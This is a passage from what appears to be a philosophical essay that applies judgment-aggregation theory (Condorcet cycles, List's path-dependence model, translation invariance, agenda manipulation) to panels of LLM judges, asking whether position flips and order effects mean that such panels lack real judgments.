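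Hedden's assumption that evidence supports only one attitude is more controversial, as he acknowledges. Without it, a panel might give more weight to thoroughness in one order and to clarity in the other, and have adequate support for both verdicts. A rule against switching standards would prevent this, but Hedden notes that it would be a separate requirement of coherence, which his theory was meant to avoid. His theory also concerns what a group *ought* to believe. A panel that flips would violate it, but so would a panel with a settled but badly supported opinion.

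There is also good reason to treat invariance as a demand that List and Pettit didn't make. In *Group Agency* they argue that an agent breaks down if it tries to act on inconsistent attitudes, because it will support actions that can't all happen. A panel that sees each pair once, in one order, never has to act on two conflicting verdicts. Breakdown is a risk only when somebody combines verdicts from several orders, for instance to build a ranking.

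Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, argues that inconsistency is a failure of rationality only in something that is already a single subject. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want diving to replace one of the programmes, two want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two want to keep *Mad Men*. These majority preferences are inconsistent, but a different pair of viewers forms each majority, so the result shows only that the viewers disagree. Townsend concludes that it begs the question to call a court irrational merely because its majorities clash. Similarly, "A is better" and "B is better" form a contradiction only if both verdicts belong to one panel with a view of its own, and whether the panel has one is the question at issue. The parallel is imperfect because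 each viewer is consistent, whereas position flips often come from individual models that change their own votes.

If how robust a group must be depends on its environment, as List and Pettit told Gaus, then a panel's judgments need to be robust across the presentations it will meet in use. When an evaluator shuffles the answers, their order is part of that environment, and a panel whose verdicts depend on the shuffle succeeds only by luck. If the evaluator always uses one fixed order, this argument gives no reason to demand invariance under a swap, though wording may still vary if users write the questions. The argument goes beyond what List and Pettit claim, but it follows fairly naturally from their reason for caring about robustness. It supports a standard of invariance by degree rather than the strict one, since a rare and peculiar paraphrase would count for little.

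### Reasoning about earlier verdicts

A group that keeps its judgments consistent within one meeting may still contradict what it decided at an earlier one. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier decisions are on record and bear on the answer, so it can't treat the question as new.

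Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that any group that avows purposes will run into the discursive dilemma and has to resolve it by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), he also claims that groups need to reason about their own attitudes to stay rational. The members have to notice when two of the group's attitudes clash and work out which one to revise.

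Many judge panels have no means of doing this. The models receive a prompt, return their votes and retain nothing from one comparison to the next. If an evaluator asks the three judges in the table about accuracy on Monday, completeness on Tuesday and acceptability on Wednesday, the panel will answer yes, yes and no. Better judges wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since no judge has contradicted itself and no single run contains a contradiction. To find the inconsistency, somebody has to compare the panel's verdicts across runs.

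A panel without a record may still have judgments. Pettit counts the bottle-righting robot as an agent even though it doesn't reason about its own attitudes, so he seems to regard such reasoning as a way for groups to achieve rationality, not as part of what agency is. If every member returned the same vote in both orders, the panel would be invariant without keeping a record. A record matters when the evaluator asks linked questions at different times, or when members' votes change with the order and the panel needs a way to detect this.

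An evaluator could supply the record by writing a program that looks for clashes between verdicts. If the evaluator also decides which verdict to revise, however, the evaluator is reasoning for the panel. Showing the models the record and letting them revise it would come closer to what Pettit has in mind. But the panel's earlier verdicts would constrain its later ones, and under sequential voting the order of the questions can determine the outcome.

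Discussion among the members isn't an adequate substitute for the kind of reasoning Pettit describes. In Feng and colleagues' debates, which mostly increased inconsistency, the copies of a model discussed only the answers in front of them. Pettit's reasoning would also require them to consider what the panel had said about the same answers in the other order.

### Rival accounts of group attitudes

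In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, the economist Robert Sugden questions whether a group agent needs to be rational. The doubt is reasonable. People remain agents despite many inconsistencies, including the failures of invariance that Tversky and Kahneman documented, and it would be odd to hold a committee to a stricter standard than its members. If group agents needn't be rational, a verdict that flips with the framing doesn't prove that a panel has no judgment. But we have plenty of other evidence that an inconsistent person has beliefs, such as their plans, explanations and everyday behavior. For a panel, we have little evidence except the verdicts, so if those form no pattern, little supports ascribing judgments to it.

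Deborah Tollefsen holds that a group is an agent if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as one, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. We ascribe beliefs and goals to a system, predict what it will do, and see whether the predictions succeed. A panel dominated by models that pick whichever answer comes first does badly on this test, because "it picks whichever answer comes first" predicts its verdicts much better than "it thinks A is better". A panel that changes its verdict on 5% of pairs when the answers are swapped does far better. Tollefsen's view therefore suits a standard that comes in degrees.

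List accepts the test but not the theory behind it. If we can successfully interpret something as an agent, he takes that as good evidence that it meets his three conditions. For an interpretationist such as Tollefsen, being interpretable in this way is all there is to being an agent. The difference matters if a panel's verdicts fit the interpretation for some unrelated reason. Suppose its members always prefer the longer answer, and the longer answer happens to be more accurate in every pair. "It favours accuracy" will then predict every verdict in both orders. For List, this success could be misleading evidence. An interpretationist can say much the same only by considering further cases where the prediction would fail, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate.

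Margaret Gilbert's account relies much less on patterns. She holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They needn't believe it personally, but they owe it to one another to speak and act accordingly, and they may rebuke a member who doesn't. An ordinary panel doesn't meet this condition, however stable its judgments are, because the models answer separately and have made no commitment to one another. If the members of a group are jointly committed to the view that A is better, a member who speaks for B because the order has changed breaks that commitment, but the flip doesn't show that the group never held the belief.

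In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey objects to accounts that make it too easy for a group to form beliefs at will. Her main example is a lie. If the board of a tobacco company could make the company believe that cigarettes are safe just by agreeing to accept it, the company would no longer be lying when it said so. According to Jeff Dunn's review of the book, she makes the same objection to premise-based voting, because a group could keep changing its aggregation rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that the premise-based account doesn't allow groups to change their rules as they wish. A group might choose its rule because it sincerely wants reliable decisions, and its charter might oblige it to keep that rule.

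An evaluator who can choose the order, the wording and the voting rule after seeing the results has the freedom that worries Lackey, and can often get the verdict they want from a panel that flips. Dunn's reply suggests fixing all three in advance. That prevents manipulation, but the verdict still depends on the choices. If the charter requires the older draft to come first, a panel whose members always vote for the first draft will favour the older one regardless of quality.

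Lackey's own account requires that a significant percentage of the group's operative members believe the proposition, and that the bases of their beliefs not add up to something substantively incoherent. Jennifer Nagel, in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, quotes her as saying that a group belief "cannot be base fragile", which means that the members' reasons must not conflict wildly. Dunn illustrates this with a university department that unanimously thinks one candidate is the best hire. Half of the members want the department to thrive and think she is the best researcher and teacher. The other half want to ruin it and think she is the worst. If new evidence shows that she is an excellent researcher, it is unclear whether this supports or undermines the department's belief.

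The unanimous vote for A in the opening case has a similar weakness. The members' bases don't conflict, but two of the three models voted for A only because it came first, which is no reason to prefer it. Proof that A contains an error should change the vote of the model that tracks content, but not the other two votes. Examining the members' bases can therefore reveal a weakness that counting votes would miss.

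But a difference in members' reasons should not by itself rule out a panel's having a judgment. Dunn imagines security advisers who all think that a country is stable, some mainly because of its economy and others mainly because of its politics. Their reasons are compatible, so Lackey's account allows the group a belief. But if the economy worsens, it is just as unclear whether the group's belief has lost its support. Dunn concludes that if this sort of fragility rules out belief, very few groups have beliefs. Nagel also doubts that every base-fragile case is beyond epistemic evaluation. Evaluators often build panels from different models to get different strengths, so most useful panels would resemble Dunn's advisers. When a panel's members have different reasons, it is harder to predict how the panel will respond to changes in the answers, which weakens the case for ascribing a judgment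 to it but does not defeat that case.

### Whether a panel without goals can judge

List and Pettit's rationality requirements all apply to agents, which have goals. List leaves room in principle for a panel of models to be an agent. He regards group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware, and a panel is a committee running on electronic hardware. But he also suggests that some weaker AI systems are best viewed as advanced tools.

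A panel arguably has representations, if its verdicts encode which answer is better. Its goals are harder to identify, because picking the better answer is what the evaluator wants from it. Townsend makes the same point about the television viewers, whose stated preferences serve the station's purpose rather than their own. If they pooled their money and bought the station, the conflict between their majorities would become a problem for them. On Pettit's account, people come to share a purpose through a joint intention. Each intends that they promote the purpose together, each intends to do their part because they believe the others intend the same, and all of them are aware of this. Models that don't know they belong to a panel can't meet these conditions.

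A typical panel also does little with its verdicts beyond returning a label, which somebody else decides how to use. Some training pipelines use the label to change another model without human review. That is closer to an action, but it wouldn't show that the panel wanted the change.

List's argument for taking group agency seriously is of little help here. He holds that we have provisional grounds to consider a group an agent if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one, as economists do when they model a firm as maximising profit. For a panel that votes once on one pair, "two of the three models chose A" fully explains the verdict. We may need beliefs and goals to explain why those two models chose A, but that would make the models agents, not the panel.

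Townsend suggests that treating a collective as an agent may help make it one, much as trusting people can make them trustworthy. He tentatively concludes that the standing of groups depends partly on recognition by others. This is plausible for people, who notice how others treat them and adjust, but a panel that retains nothing between runs cannot do this.

Most panels, then, probably aren't agents. Whether they can still judge depends on what a judgment is. On one common view, beliefs are states that combine with desires to produce action, so a system without desires has no beliefs, and a panel without goals judges nothing even if it is perfectly invariant. The definition of judgment used so far doesn't mention desires, so it allows a panel to have judgments without having desires. List and Pettit's theorem is compatible with this weaker notion because its proof involves only assent to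 linked propositions, not goals.

The weaker notion better suits the ordinary question about panels. Someone who asks whether a panel really judged A to be better usually wants to know whether the verdict reflects the answers, not whether the panel has goals. But the weaker notion also removes one of the main arguments for holding panels to standards of rationality. Pettit describes these standards as desiderata of agency because agents generally do better if they meet them, which gives a panel that isn't an agent no reason to meet them. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* separates the challenge of reaching consistent judgments from that of reaching true ones, and a panel faces the second whether or not it is an agent. If one of two answers is correct, a panel that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped is wrong in one of the two orders.

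## How the order of questions or candidates can decide a verdict

The order in which candidates are considered can change a panel's verdict even if no member changes a vote. When stable voters decide one question between two candidates, the majority picks the same winner in either order. But an evaluator with three candidates often compares them two at a time, and the winner may then depend on which pair comes first.

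### A knock-out among three candidates

Suppose three judge models rank answers A, B and C, and no change of order or wording affects any of the rankings:

- Model 1: A over B over C
- Model 2: B over C over A
- Model 3: C over A over B

The panel prefers A to B by two votes to one (Models 1 and 3), B to C by two to one (Models 1 and 2), and C to A by two to one (Models 2 and 3). These majority preferences form a cycle, although each model's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785.

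If the evaluator runs a knock-out, in which the winner of one match meets the remaining answer, the schedule decides the result:

| First match | Winner | Enters last | Winner of the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| A against C | C | B | B |

Whichever answer enters last wins, because it always meets the one answer that it can beat.

An evaluator who checked this panel for position flips would find none, because swapping the two answers within a match changes no votes. The evaluator would find the problem only by changing the order of the matches, or by running all three and noticing that the results form a circle. If each model were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, a circle would occur in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%. Circles will be less common when the judges mostly agree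 and more common when there are more candidates.

Single judge models can have circular preferences too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) attributes them partly to position bias and partly to the models' own reasoning, and *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt to reduce them with six prompt templates had limited success. Better prompts for the members wouldn't help the panel above, because each member's preferences are already transitive and the circle appears only when their votes are counted together.

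The same circle can distort a leaderboard. Many evaluation frameworks compare every model with one fixed baseline, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* finds that the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. In the example, C ranks first if the baseline is A, A if it is B, and B if it is C. The paper proposes a round-robin tournament instead, in which every candidate meets every other. In the example, each answer would win once, and a three-way tie describes this panel's preferences better than any single winner would.

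### List's model of sequential decisions

Order can also matter when a panel answers a series of linked questions about one candidate. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, a working paper published in 2004) gives a general model of such decisions. An agent's initial disposition on a proposition is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. For a group, this may be the majority vote. The decision path is the order in which the agent considers the propositions.

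The agent takes the propositions one at a time. It follows its initial disposition unless the propositions it has already accepted settle the matter, in which case it accepts whatever they entail. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule. Write δ(φ) = 1 if the agent is disposed to accept φ and 0 if it isn't, and let Φₜ be the set of propositions it has accepted by step t. Φ₀ is empty. When the agent reaches φₜ,

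- if Φₜ₋₁ entails φₜ, it adds φₜ;
- if Φₜ₋₁ entails not-φₜ, it adds not-φₜ;
- if Φₜ₋₁ entails neither, it adds φₜ if δ(φₜ) = 1, and otherwise adds nothing.

A decision is path-dependent if two paths give different results from the same dispositions.

In List's example, a three-member government votes on whether to spend more on education, health and defence and whether to raise taxes. The members all agree that increasing all three budgets would require a tax rise. Each member supports a different two of the three increases, and all of them oppose higher taxes. If taxes come up first, the government unanimously rules out a rise, accepts more spending on education and health by two votes to one, then has to refuse the defence increase even though two members want it. If taxes come up last, the government accepts all three increases and commits itself to a tax rise that every member opposes.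 The majority views conflict in the same way as in the discursive dilemma, but here the order of the votes determines which majority view the government overrules.

The knock-out works the same way. When A meets B first, the panel accepts "A is better than B" and then "C is better than A". If "better than" is transitive, these entail "C is better than B", so the knock-out never puts B against C, even though B would have won that match. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, point out that order effects in pairwise choice are a special case of the model if each choice is treated as accepting a proposition about which option is better.

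List proves that two paths can lead an agent to contradictory conclusions about φ exactly when its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to φ, meaning that one consistent set of propositions it is disposed to accept entails φ and another such set entails not-φ. If the agent starts with the first set, it accepts every proposition in that set and must then accept φ. If it starts with the second, it must accept not-φ. Conversely, the rule lets an agent accept a proposition only if its dispositions support that proposition, so it can reach opposite conclusions only if its dispositions support both.

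In a milder kind of path dependence, one path leads to a verdict and another leads to none. This happens when an agent's dispositions are consistent but it has no disposition to accept something that follows from them. If a judge model declares a tie whenever it has no view, its verdicts will move between a tie and a win depending on the path, as many did in the studies by Feng and colleagues and Mikhailov and colleagues. On this account, such a change is a smaller fault than a change of winner, because the judge has failed to draw a conclusion but hasn't contradicted itself.

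A sufficiently rational individual can avoid path dependence, but List proves that a group can't always do so. Under conditions much like those of List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, every voting rule has some combinations of members' views for which the order of the questions affects the outcome.

A panel can avoid the problem by giving up one of those conditions. If it accepts only what every member accepts, order makes no difference, but a single dissenter can block a verdict. Requiring a high enough supermajority rules out contradictory conclusions, though order may still determine whether the panel reaches any conclusion. Letting one consistent judge decide everything also works, but then the other judges have no influence.

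List finds a more attractive solution when the members' views have a certain structure. Suppose we can line up an odd number of judges, perhaps from strict to lenient, so that on every proposition those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on every proposition, so it is as consistent as that judge. The evaluator might not know beforehand which judge is in the middle, but the majority's verdicts give them no information beyond that judge's own answers.

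### Conflicting reasons in a single judge

Gold and List use the model to explain framing effects in individuals. They propose that an agent shows a framing effect if and only if two conditions hold. The logical condition is that two decision paths lead the agent to opposite conclusions on the target proposition. By List's theorem, this can happen only if the agent's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent. The empirical condition is that two presentations of the problem actually lead the agent to take those paths. They apply this to Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, in which describing the outcomes as lives saved or as lives lost brings different principles to mind.

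Suppose a judge model has to choose between answers X and Y. It is disposed to accept "X cites its sources" and "if X cites its sources, X is better", but also to reject "X is better", perhaps because Y reads more smoothly. No two of these dispositions conflict, but the three can't all be right. The result depends on the order in which the judge considers them:

| Order of consideration | What the judge concludes about the last item | Verdict |
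|---|---|---|
| Sources, criterion, verdict | X is better after all | X |
| Verdict, sources, criterion | Citing sources doesn't make X better | Y |
| Verdict, criterion, sources | X doesn't cite its sources | Y |

In each row the judge overrules whichever disposition it reaches last. The bottom row looks strange because the judge denies a fact it could check by reading X. Gold and List acknowledge that paths on which values overrule facts may seem unrealistic, but they don't think one can rule them out without evidence. An evaluator could look for such paths by asking a judge model for its verdict and then its reasons, and checking whether the reasons misdescribe the answers.

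This judge's verdict will flip if the prompt changes which question it considers first. Asked "Which answer is better?", it might give a verdict immediately, whereas "Check the sources, then say which answer is better" would probably make it consider the sources first. A change like Yagubyan's second prompt template, which told the judge to work step by step, could have the same effect. If every prompt led the judge to consider the sources first, its verdict would never flip and its inconsistency would stay hidden.

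Gold and List also apply the model to cases where the description stays the same but the method of asking changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with similar average returns. In one pair, both gambles were worth $1.40 on average. The safer one gave an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one gave a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. People tended to choose the safer gamble to play but ask a higher price for the riskier one. When the experimenters repeated the study in a casino, 81% of the participants who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one.

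Gold and List suggest that choosing between gambles makes people think first about the chance of winning, while pricing them makes people think first about the size of the prize. They cite some independent support from Schkade and Johnson, who found that people whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Evaluators can similarly ask a judge model to pick the better answer or to score each one. If scoring emphasizes different criteria, the answer that loses the direct comparison could get the higher score.

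### Whether a flip is evidence of attitudes

On this model, a flip is evidence that the agent has attitudes, because an agent with no dispositions would accept nothing on any path and so could never reach opposite conclusions. The judge in the example has views about whether X cites its sources and whether that matters, and it is inclined towards Y, but it has no settled judgment on whether X is better.

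The judge does not have such a judgment merely because it rejects "X is better" whenever it considers that proposition alone. Considering the proposition alone is one more presentation, and the judge no longer rejects it when the sources come up first. The verdict it reaches through the sources is no more clearly its real opinion, since on further thought it might give up the criterion instead. Gold and List quote Tversky and Kahneman's observation that people want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency once they notice it. That seems to describe this judge, and few would say that a person in the same position had no beliefs about the two answers.

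The conclusion is weaker for a panel. A single judge that flips in the way Gold and List describe probably has conflicting attitudes, but a panel may flip even though each member's attitudes are consistent. List says that treating a majority verdict as a group's attitude requires no assumption about group minds. This makes the model easy to apply, but the model can't show that a panel has attitudes in any richer sense, because it counts vote totals as attitudes from the start. In the knock-out, each member has a consistent ranking, and only the totals are inconsistent. Townsend's point about the television viewers applies here too, because a critic can say that the three models disagree and that none of them is undecided.

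### Fixing the order in advance

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit count sequential procedures among the natural ways for a group to decide. There are often good reasons to let earlier decisions bind later ones. Courts follow precedent, and a government that breaks its commitments may lose credibility. An evaluator might therefore argue that path dependence is harmless as long as the panel adopts one order in advance and keeps to it, because the same votes then always produce the same verdict.

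The knock-out shows what is wrong with this defence. Suppose the panel always takes the answers in alphabetical order, so that A meets B and the winner meets C. C wins every time. But if the evaluator withdraws the losing answer A, B beats C by two votes to one. Anyone who judged C the best of the three would also think C better than B, yet this panel prefers B when asked directly. Relabelling the answers could also change the winner. The alphabetical rule is a convention for picking a winner, like drawing lots to settle a tie, and its consistency is no evidence that the panel judges C to be best.

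A fixed order is easier to justify when the subject supplies a reason for it. List allows a decision path to represent the relative weight of the propositions instead of their order in time. Someone evaluating medical answers has good reason to settle accuracy before style, because a well-written error can hurt a patient. A panel that settled style first would be applying a different standard. The two orders then arguably pose different problems by Tversky and Kahneman's criterion, so different verdicts needn't violate framing invariance. The same argument can't be made for alphabetical order. List concludes that if the path affects the outcome, justifying the path becomes crucial.

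Even a well-justified order isn't enough if the panel keeps no record of what it has accepted, because a later verdict may then contradict an earlier one. If the panel keeps a record and is bound by it, the propositions it has accepted will explain and predict its later verdicts, as judgments should. The panel might have reached a different conclusion in a different order, but many people would also have formed different beliefs that way, and we don't usually deny that they hold the beliefs they have.

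A record would also stop the alphabetical panel from contradicting itself, but it would commit the panel to preferring C to B, against two of its three members, solely because of how the answers are labelled. Those labels are no grounds for a preference, so the case for ascribing a judgment to a path-dependent panel is strongest when somebody can defend the order and the panel follows its record.

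Even if the panel always uses the same order, path dependence can distort the votes themselves, because members may gain by voting insincerely. In the alphabetical knock-out, Model 1 ranks C last, and C wins. If Model 1 voted for B in the opening match, B would win that match and then beat C in the final, so Model 1 would get its second choice instead of its last. Models that don't know the schedule can't do this, but a model that knew it and had written one of the answers might. List proves that under majority voting no member can gain this way if every path would lead to the same outcome.

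### Flips without a chain of reasons

In the model, a flip is explained by the reasons an agent considers before reaching its verdict, but a judge that always picks the first answer may not consider any. One could credit it with the principle "the answer listed first is better", but when the evaluator swaps the answers, a different answer satisfies that principle. The swap has then changed one of the facts, not just the order in which the judge considers the same propositions. The judge flips on every pair even though its dispositions are consistent in each presentation and therefore, by List's theorem, not path-dependent.

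Like List and Pettit's theory, the model treats acceptance as all or nothing. Gold and List say that it doesn't explicitly represent choices as numerical trade-offs, although an agent's reasons may include calculations. A judge that weighs thoroughness against clarity might change its verdict because new wording slightly changes the weights, without accepting any inconsistent set of propositions.

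Some position flips may still fit this account. A judge that reads A first may think of A's strengths first and adopt a criterion that favours A, and priority to the past would then make it lean towards the first slot. A lean towards the last slot, like GPT-4o-mini's on machine-written summaries, would need a different rule, such as priority to the present, which List mentions. Under that rule, the agent keeps its newest disposition and revises what it accepted earlier. An evaluator can check whether the answers' merits are involved by putting the same answer in both slots. If the judge still favours one slot, the preference can't come from any difference between the answers.

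## Why few voting rules survive a change in how the issues are described

An evaluator has to choose which questions to ask a panel, as well as their order. When propositions depend on one another logically, the panel can vote on some and infer the rest, and there is usually more than one way to divide them. The decision frame is the choice of which propositions to treat as basic. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) proved that, once there are enough basic propositions, no voting rule can give the same result in every equivalent frame while also answering every question and treating all members equally.

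### Bonn and Berlin

In 1991 the German parliament debated whether it should move from Bonn to Berlin, and whether the government should too. Cariani and colleagues imagine a committee of three deciding both questions, and assume that each institution must end up in one of the two cities.

| | Parliament moves? | Government moves? | Same city? | Both move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
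| Member 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure, voting only on the basic propositions. If it votes on whether the parliament moves and whether the government moves, both proposals pass, so both institutions go to Berlin. The real parliament also considered a motion to keep the two institutions together. If the committee votes on whether the parliament moves and whether the two share a city, the first proposal passes and the second fails, so the parliament goes to Berlin and the government stays in Bonn. Either pair of answers settles where both institutions go, and no member has changed their mind between the two votes.

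Cariani and colleagues think a third frame is just as good. In it, the committee votes on whether the government moves and whether the two institutions share a city. With the votes in the table, only the government then moves, so each member's plan wins in one of the three frames. A direct vote on moving both institutions fails whatever the frame, but that result leaves open which of the other three plans the committee should adopt.

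The three judges who disagreed about whether an answer was accurate and complete voted in the same pattern. Their panel passes the answer if the evaluator asks whether it is accurate and whether it is complete, but fails it if the evaluator asks instead whether it is accurate and whether it is either both accurate and complete or neither.

### Translation invariance

A complete opinion answers every basic question, so k yes-or-no questions allow 2ᵏ complete opinions. A change of frame gives these opinions new labels. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the four plans for Bonn and Berlin look like this:

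| Plan | Parliament moves, government moves | Parliament moves, same city |
|---|---|---|
| Both move | 11 | 11 |
| Only the parliament moves | 10 | 10 |
| Only the government moves | 01 | 00 |
| Neither moves | 00 | 01 |

This change of frame swaps the labels 01 and 00 and leaves the other two alone. Cariani and colleagues define a translation τ as any such permutation of the complete opinions. Let v be the list of the members' opinions, τ(v) the same list after translating each one, and A the aggregation rule. The rule is translation invariant if, for every τ and every v,

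τ(A(v)) = A(τ(v)).

Translating the panel's opinion must give the same result as translating the members' opinions and then voting. The premise-based procedure fails this condition. When the members' opinions are 11, 10 and 01, it returns 11, which the translation leaves unchanged. Translating the members' opinions first gives 11, 10 and 00, and the procedure then returns 10.

Cariani and colleagues say that translation invariance, like treating voters equally, is usually but not always desirable. Without translation invariance, a group has to agree on a frame before it can vote. It may have no good way to do so, and whoever chooses the frame may be able to control the result.

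### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a voting rule must return a complete opinion, and there are n voters and at least log₂(n + 2) basic propositions. Then, by the theorem, the rule is translation invariant if and only if it always adopts one voter's whole opinion and the choice of voter depends only on who agrees with whom. Cariani and colleagues call these rules sectarian because they group voters with identical opinions into sects and pick a winning sect.

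Suppose the rule sometimes returns an opinion w that no member holds. The members hold at most n different opinions, and there are at least n + 2 possible ones, so there is another opinion x that nobody holds either. The translation that swaps w and x and leaves everything else alone changes no member's opinion, so the rule must return w again. But invariance requires it to return x, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore always return some member's opinion.

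An invariant rule can choose a member only on the basis of who agrees with whom. If this pattern is the same in two votes, some translation turns one set of opinions into the other, so the rule must choose the same member, or at least the same sect, both times. Conversely, a translation never changes who agrees with whom, so any rule that depends only on this pattern is invariant.

A sectarian rule need not be a dictatorship. One fairly sensible example adopts the most common complete opinion and, in a tie, the tied opinion held by the member who comes earliest on a fixed list. But no sectarian rule treats its members equally. Suppose no two members agree and the rule adopts Model 1's opinion. If Models 1 and 2 exchange opinions, there is still no agreement, so the rule must again adopt Model 1's opinion, which is now the one Model 2 held before. If the rule treated members equally, the exchange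 would not have changed the result.

Cariani and colleagues also prove that a translation-invariant rule, under the same conditions, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation by its members. Suppose three judge models fill in three different scoresheets. Ties go to Model 1, so the panel calls the answer clear, as Model 1 does, although Models 2 and 3 call it unclear. If Model 2 copies Model 3's entire scoresheet, that scoresheet has two votes and the panel calls the answer unclear. Judge models that vote separately could rarely exploit this, since they don't see one another's scoresheets, but it is still troubling that Model 2 can change the panel's verdict on clarity without changing its own vote on clarity.

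A group must therefore accept a dictator, a rule its members can manipulate, or a rule whose results depend on how the issues are described. Whoever sets the questions can manipulate a rule of the third kind.

Breaking ties at random avoids the unequal treatment. Every member then has the same influence, and each verdict has the same probability in every frame. But the same votes may produce different verdicts on different runs.

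### When the theorem applies

An evaluator can't use this theorem to excuse position flips. "Is A better than B?" is one basic question with two possible opinions, and a translation can only leave those opinions unchanged or swap them. Majority voting among an odd number of judges is invariant under both. The theorem also assumes that every judge keeps the same opinion when the frame changes, whereas a position flip on a single pair requires some judges to change their votes.

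For three judges, log₂(5) is about 2.3, so the theorem needs three basic propositions. Three are enough for panels of up to six judges, and four for up to fourteen. Most rubrics, the lists of criteria judges use to score an answer, are long enough to meet this requirement.

Below the bound, there can be invariant rules that treat members equally. With three judges and two basic propositions, a rule could adopt any opinion that at least two judges share and, when all three differ, the one opinion that nobody holds. This rule is invariant because a translation can't change which judges agree or which opinion is left over. But it is absurd, because when the judges' opinions are 11, 10 and 01, the panel returns 00 and so rates the answer inaccurate and incomplete, even though two of the three judges accept each criterion.

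The theorem arguably covers too many frames, including some that nobody would put in a rubric. With three basic propositions, for example, one of the swaps in the proof could replace "the answer is clear" with "exactly one of these is true: the answer is clear; the answer is both accurate and complete". But excluding such frames still leaves little choice of rule in some cases. Suppose we allow only negated questions and new questions of the Bonn and Berlin kind, which ask whether two old questions have the same answer. A short calculation shows that when three judges all differ, an equal-handed complete rule must still accept the propositions that exactly one or all three of them accept, and no others. It therefore rejects every criterion that has two votes out of three.

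### Invariance at the price of silence

A voting rule can satisfy both invariance and equal treatment if the panel may leave questions open, a relaxation that List and Pettit also came to allow. Cariani and colleagues describe a rule that returns the most popular complete opinion, or all of them if several tie. The panel then accepts only what those opinions have in common. In the Bonn and Berlin example, the three members' plans tie, so the rule returns all three. Each plan moves at least one institution, so the committee accepts that at least one should move but doesn't decide about either one.

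Long rubrics would make such ties common, because two judges who differ on a single criterion hold different complete opinions. Cariani and colleagues prove that a rule can't be invariant if it gives weight to near-agreement, for instance by choosing the opinion that differs from the members' opinions on the fewest criteria in total. The only distance measures that stay the same under every translation treat all different opinions as equally far apart. In the Bonn and Berlin example, the plan to move both institutions differs from the plan to move only the government on one question in the parliament-and-government frame, but on two in the parliament-and-same-city frame.

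### Changing which issues come to a vote

Translations keep the overall content of the vote fixed, but an evaluator can also add or remove issues. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2013) imagines a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise.

| Proposition | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
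| Prices will rise | yes | no | no | no |
| The economy will grow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If the economy grows, prices will rise | yes | yes | no | yes |

A direct vote on inflation would go against the chair, so the chair removes that question and puts the other two to a vote. Both pass, and together they entail inflation.

Dietrich proves that hardly any voting rule is immune to agenda manipulation. He requires that the verdict on a proposition put to a vote not depend on which other issues are on the agenda, and that nobody be able to reverse a conclusion that every member supports, even one that is only implicit in their votes. If the rule must also follow the members whenever they agree on everything, only dictatorship meets these requirements on agendas with more than two issues, except for one special kind of agenda. The theorem assumes at least three members whose own views don't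 change with the agenda, and a rule that accepts any combination of consistent and complete opinions and returns a consistent and complete one.

The exception is a set of nested issues, such as whether an answer deserves at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, or 5 points. Majority voting on these questions gives the panel the median of the judges' scores. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, likewise takes the median of three judges' scores. But even on a simple scale, this method doesn't protect every implicit verdict. If three judges give 3, 4 and 5, the median is 4, yet the panel would vote two to one against "this answer deserves exactly 4". Dietrich shows that with two or more issues, only dictatorships and constant rules protect all implicit verdicts.

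The same problem can arise with two sensible versions of one rubric. Suppose an answer has two paragraphs and passes only if every claim in both is true and sourced. Judge 1 finds a false claim in the opening paragraph, Judge 2 finds one in the closing paragraph, and Judge 3 finds no fault. If the panel votes on "every claim is true" and "every claim has a source", the first fails by two votes to one, and so the answer fails. If it votes on "the opening paragraph is true and sourced" and "the closing paragraph is true and sourced", each passes by two votes to one, and so the answer passes. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a language model to split a criterion into necessary parts joined by "and", and either version would fit that description.

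### What invariance would cost a panel with a rubric

Suppose three judges score an answer on twelve yes-or-no criteria, and each judge is right on each criterion 90% of the time, independently. Taking the majority on each criterion gives a completely correct scoresheet about 71% of the time. A translation-invariant panel has to adopt one judge's whole scoresheet. If it adopts any scoresheet that two judges share and otherwise uses Model 1's, its scoresheet is completely correct only about 34% of the time. A given pair of judges produces identical scoresheets only about 9% of the time, so the panel usually falls back on Model 1's. Real judges share many of their errors, which would narrow the gap, but an evaluator would still lose much of the benefit of having several judges.

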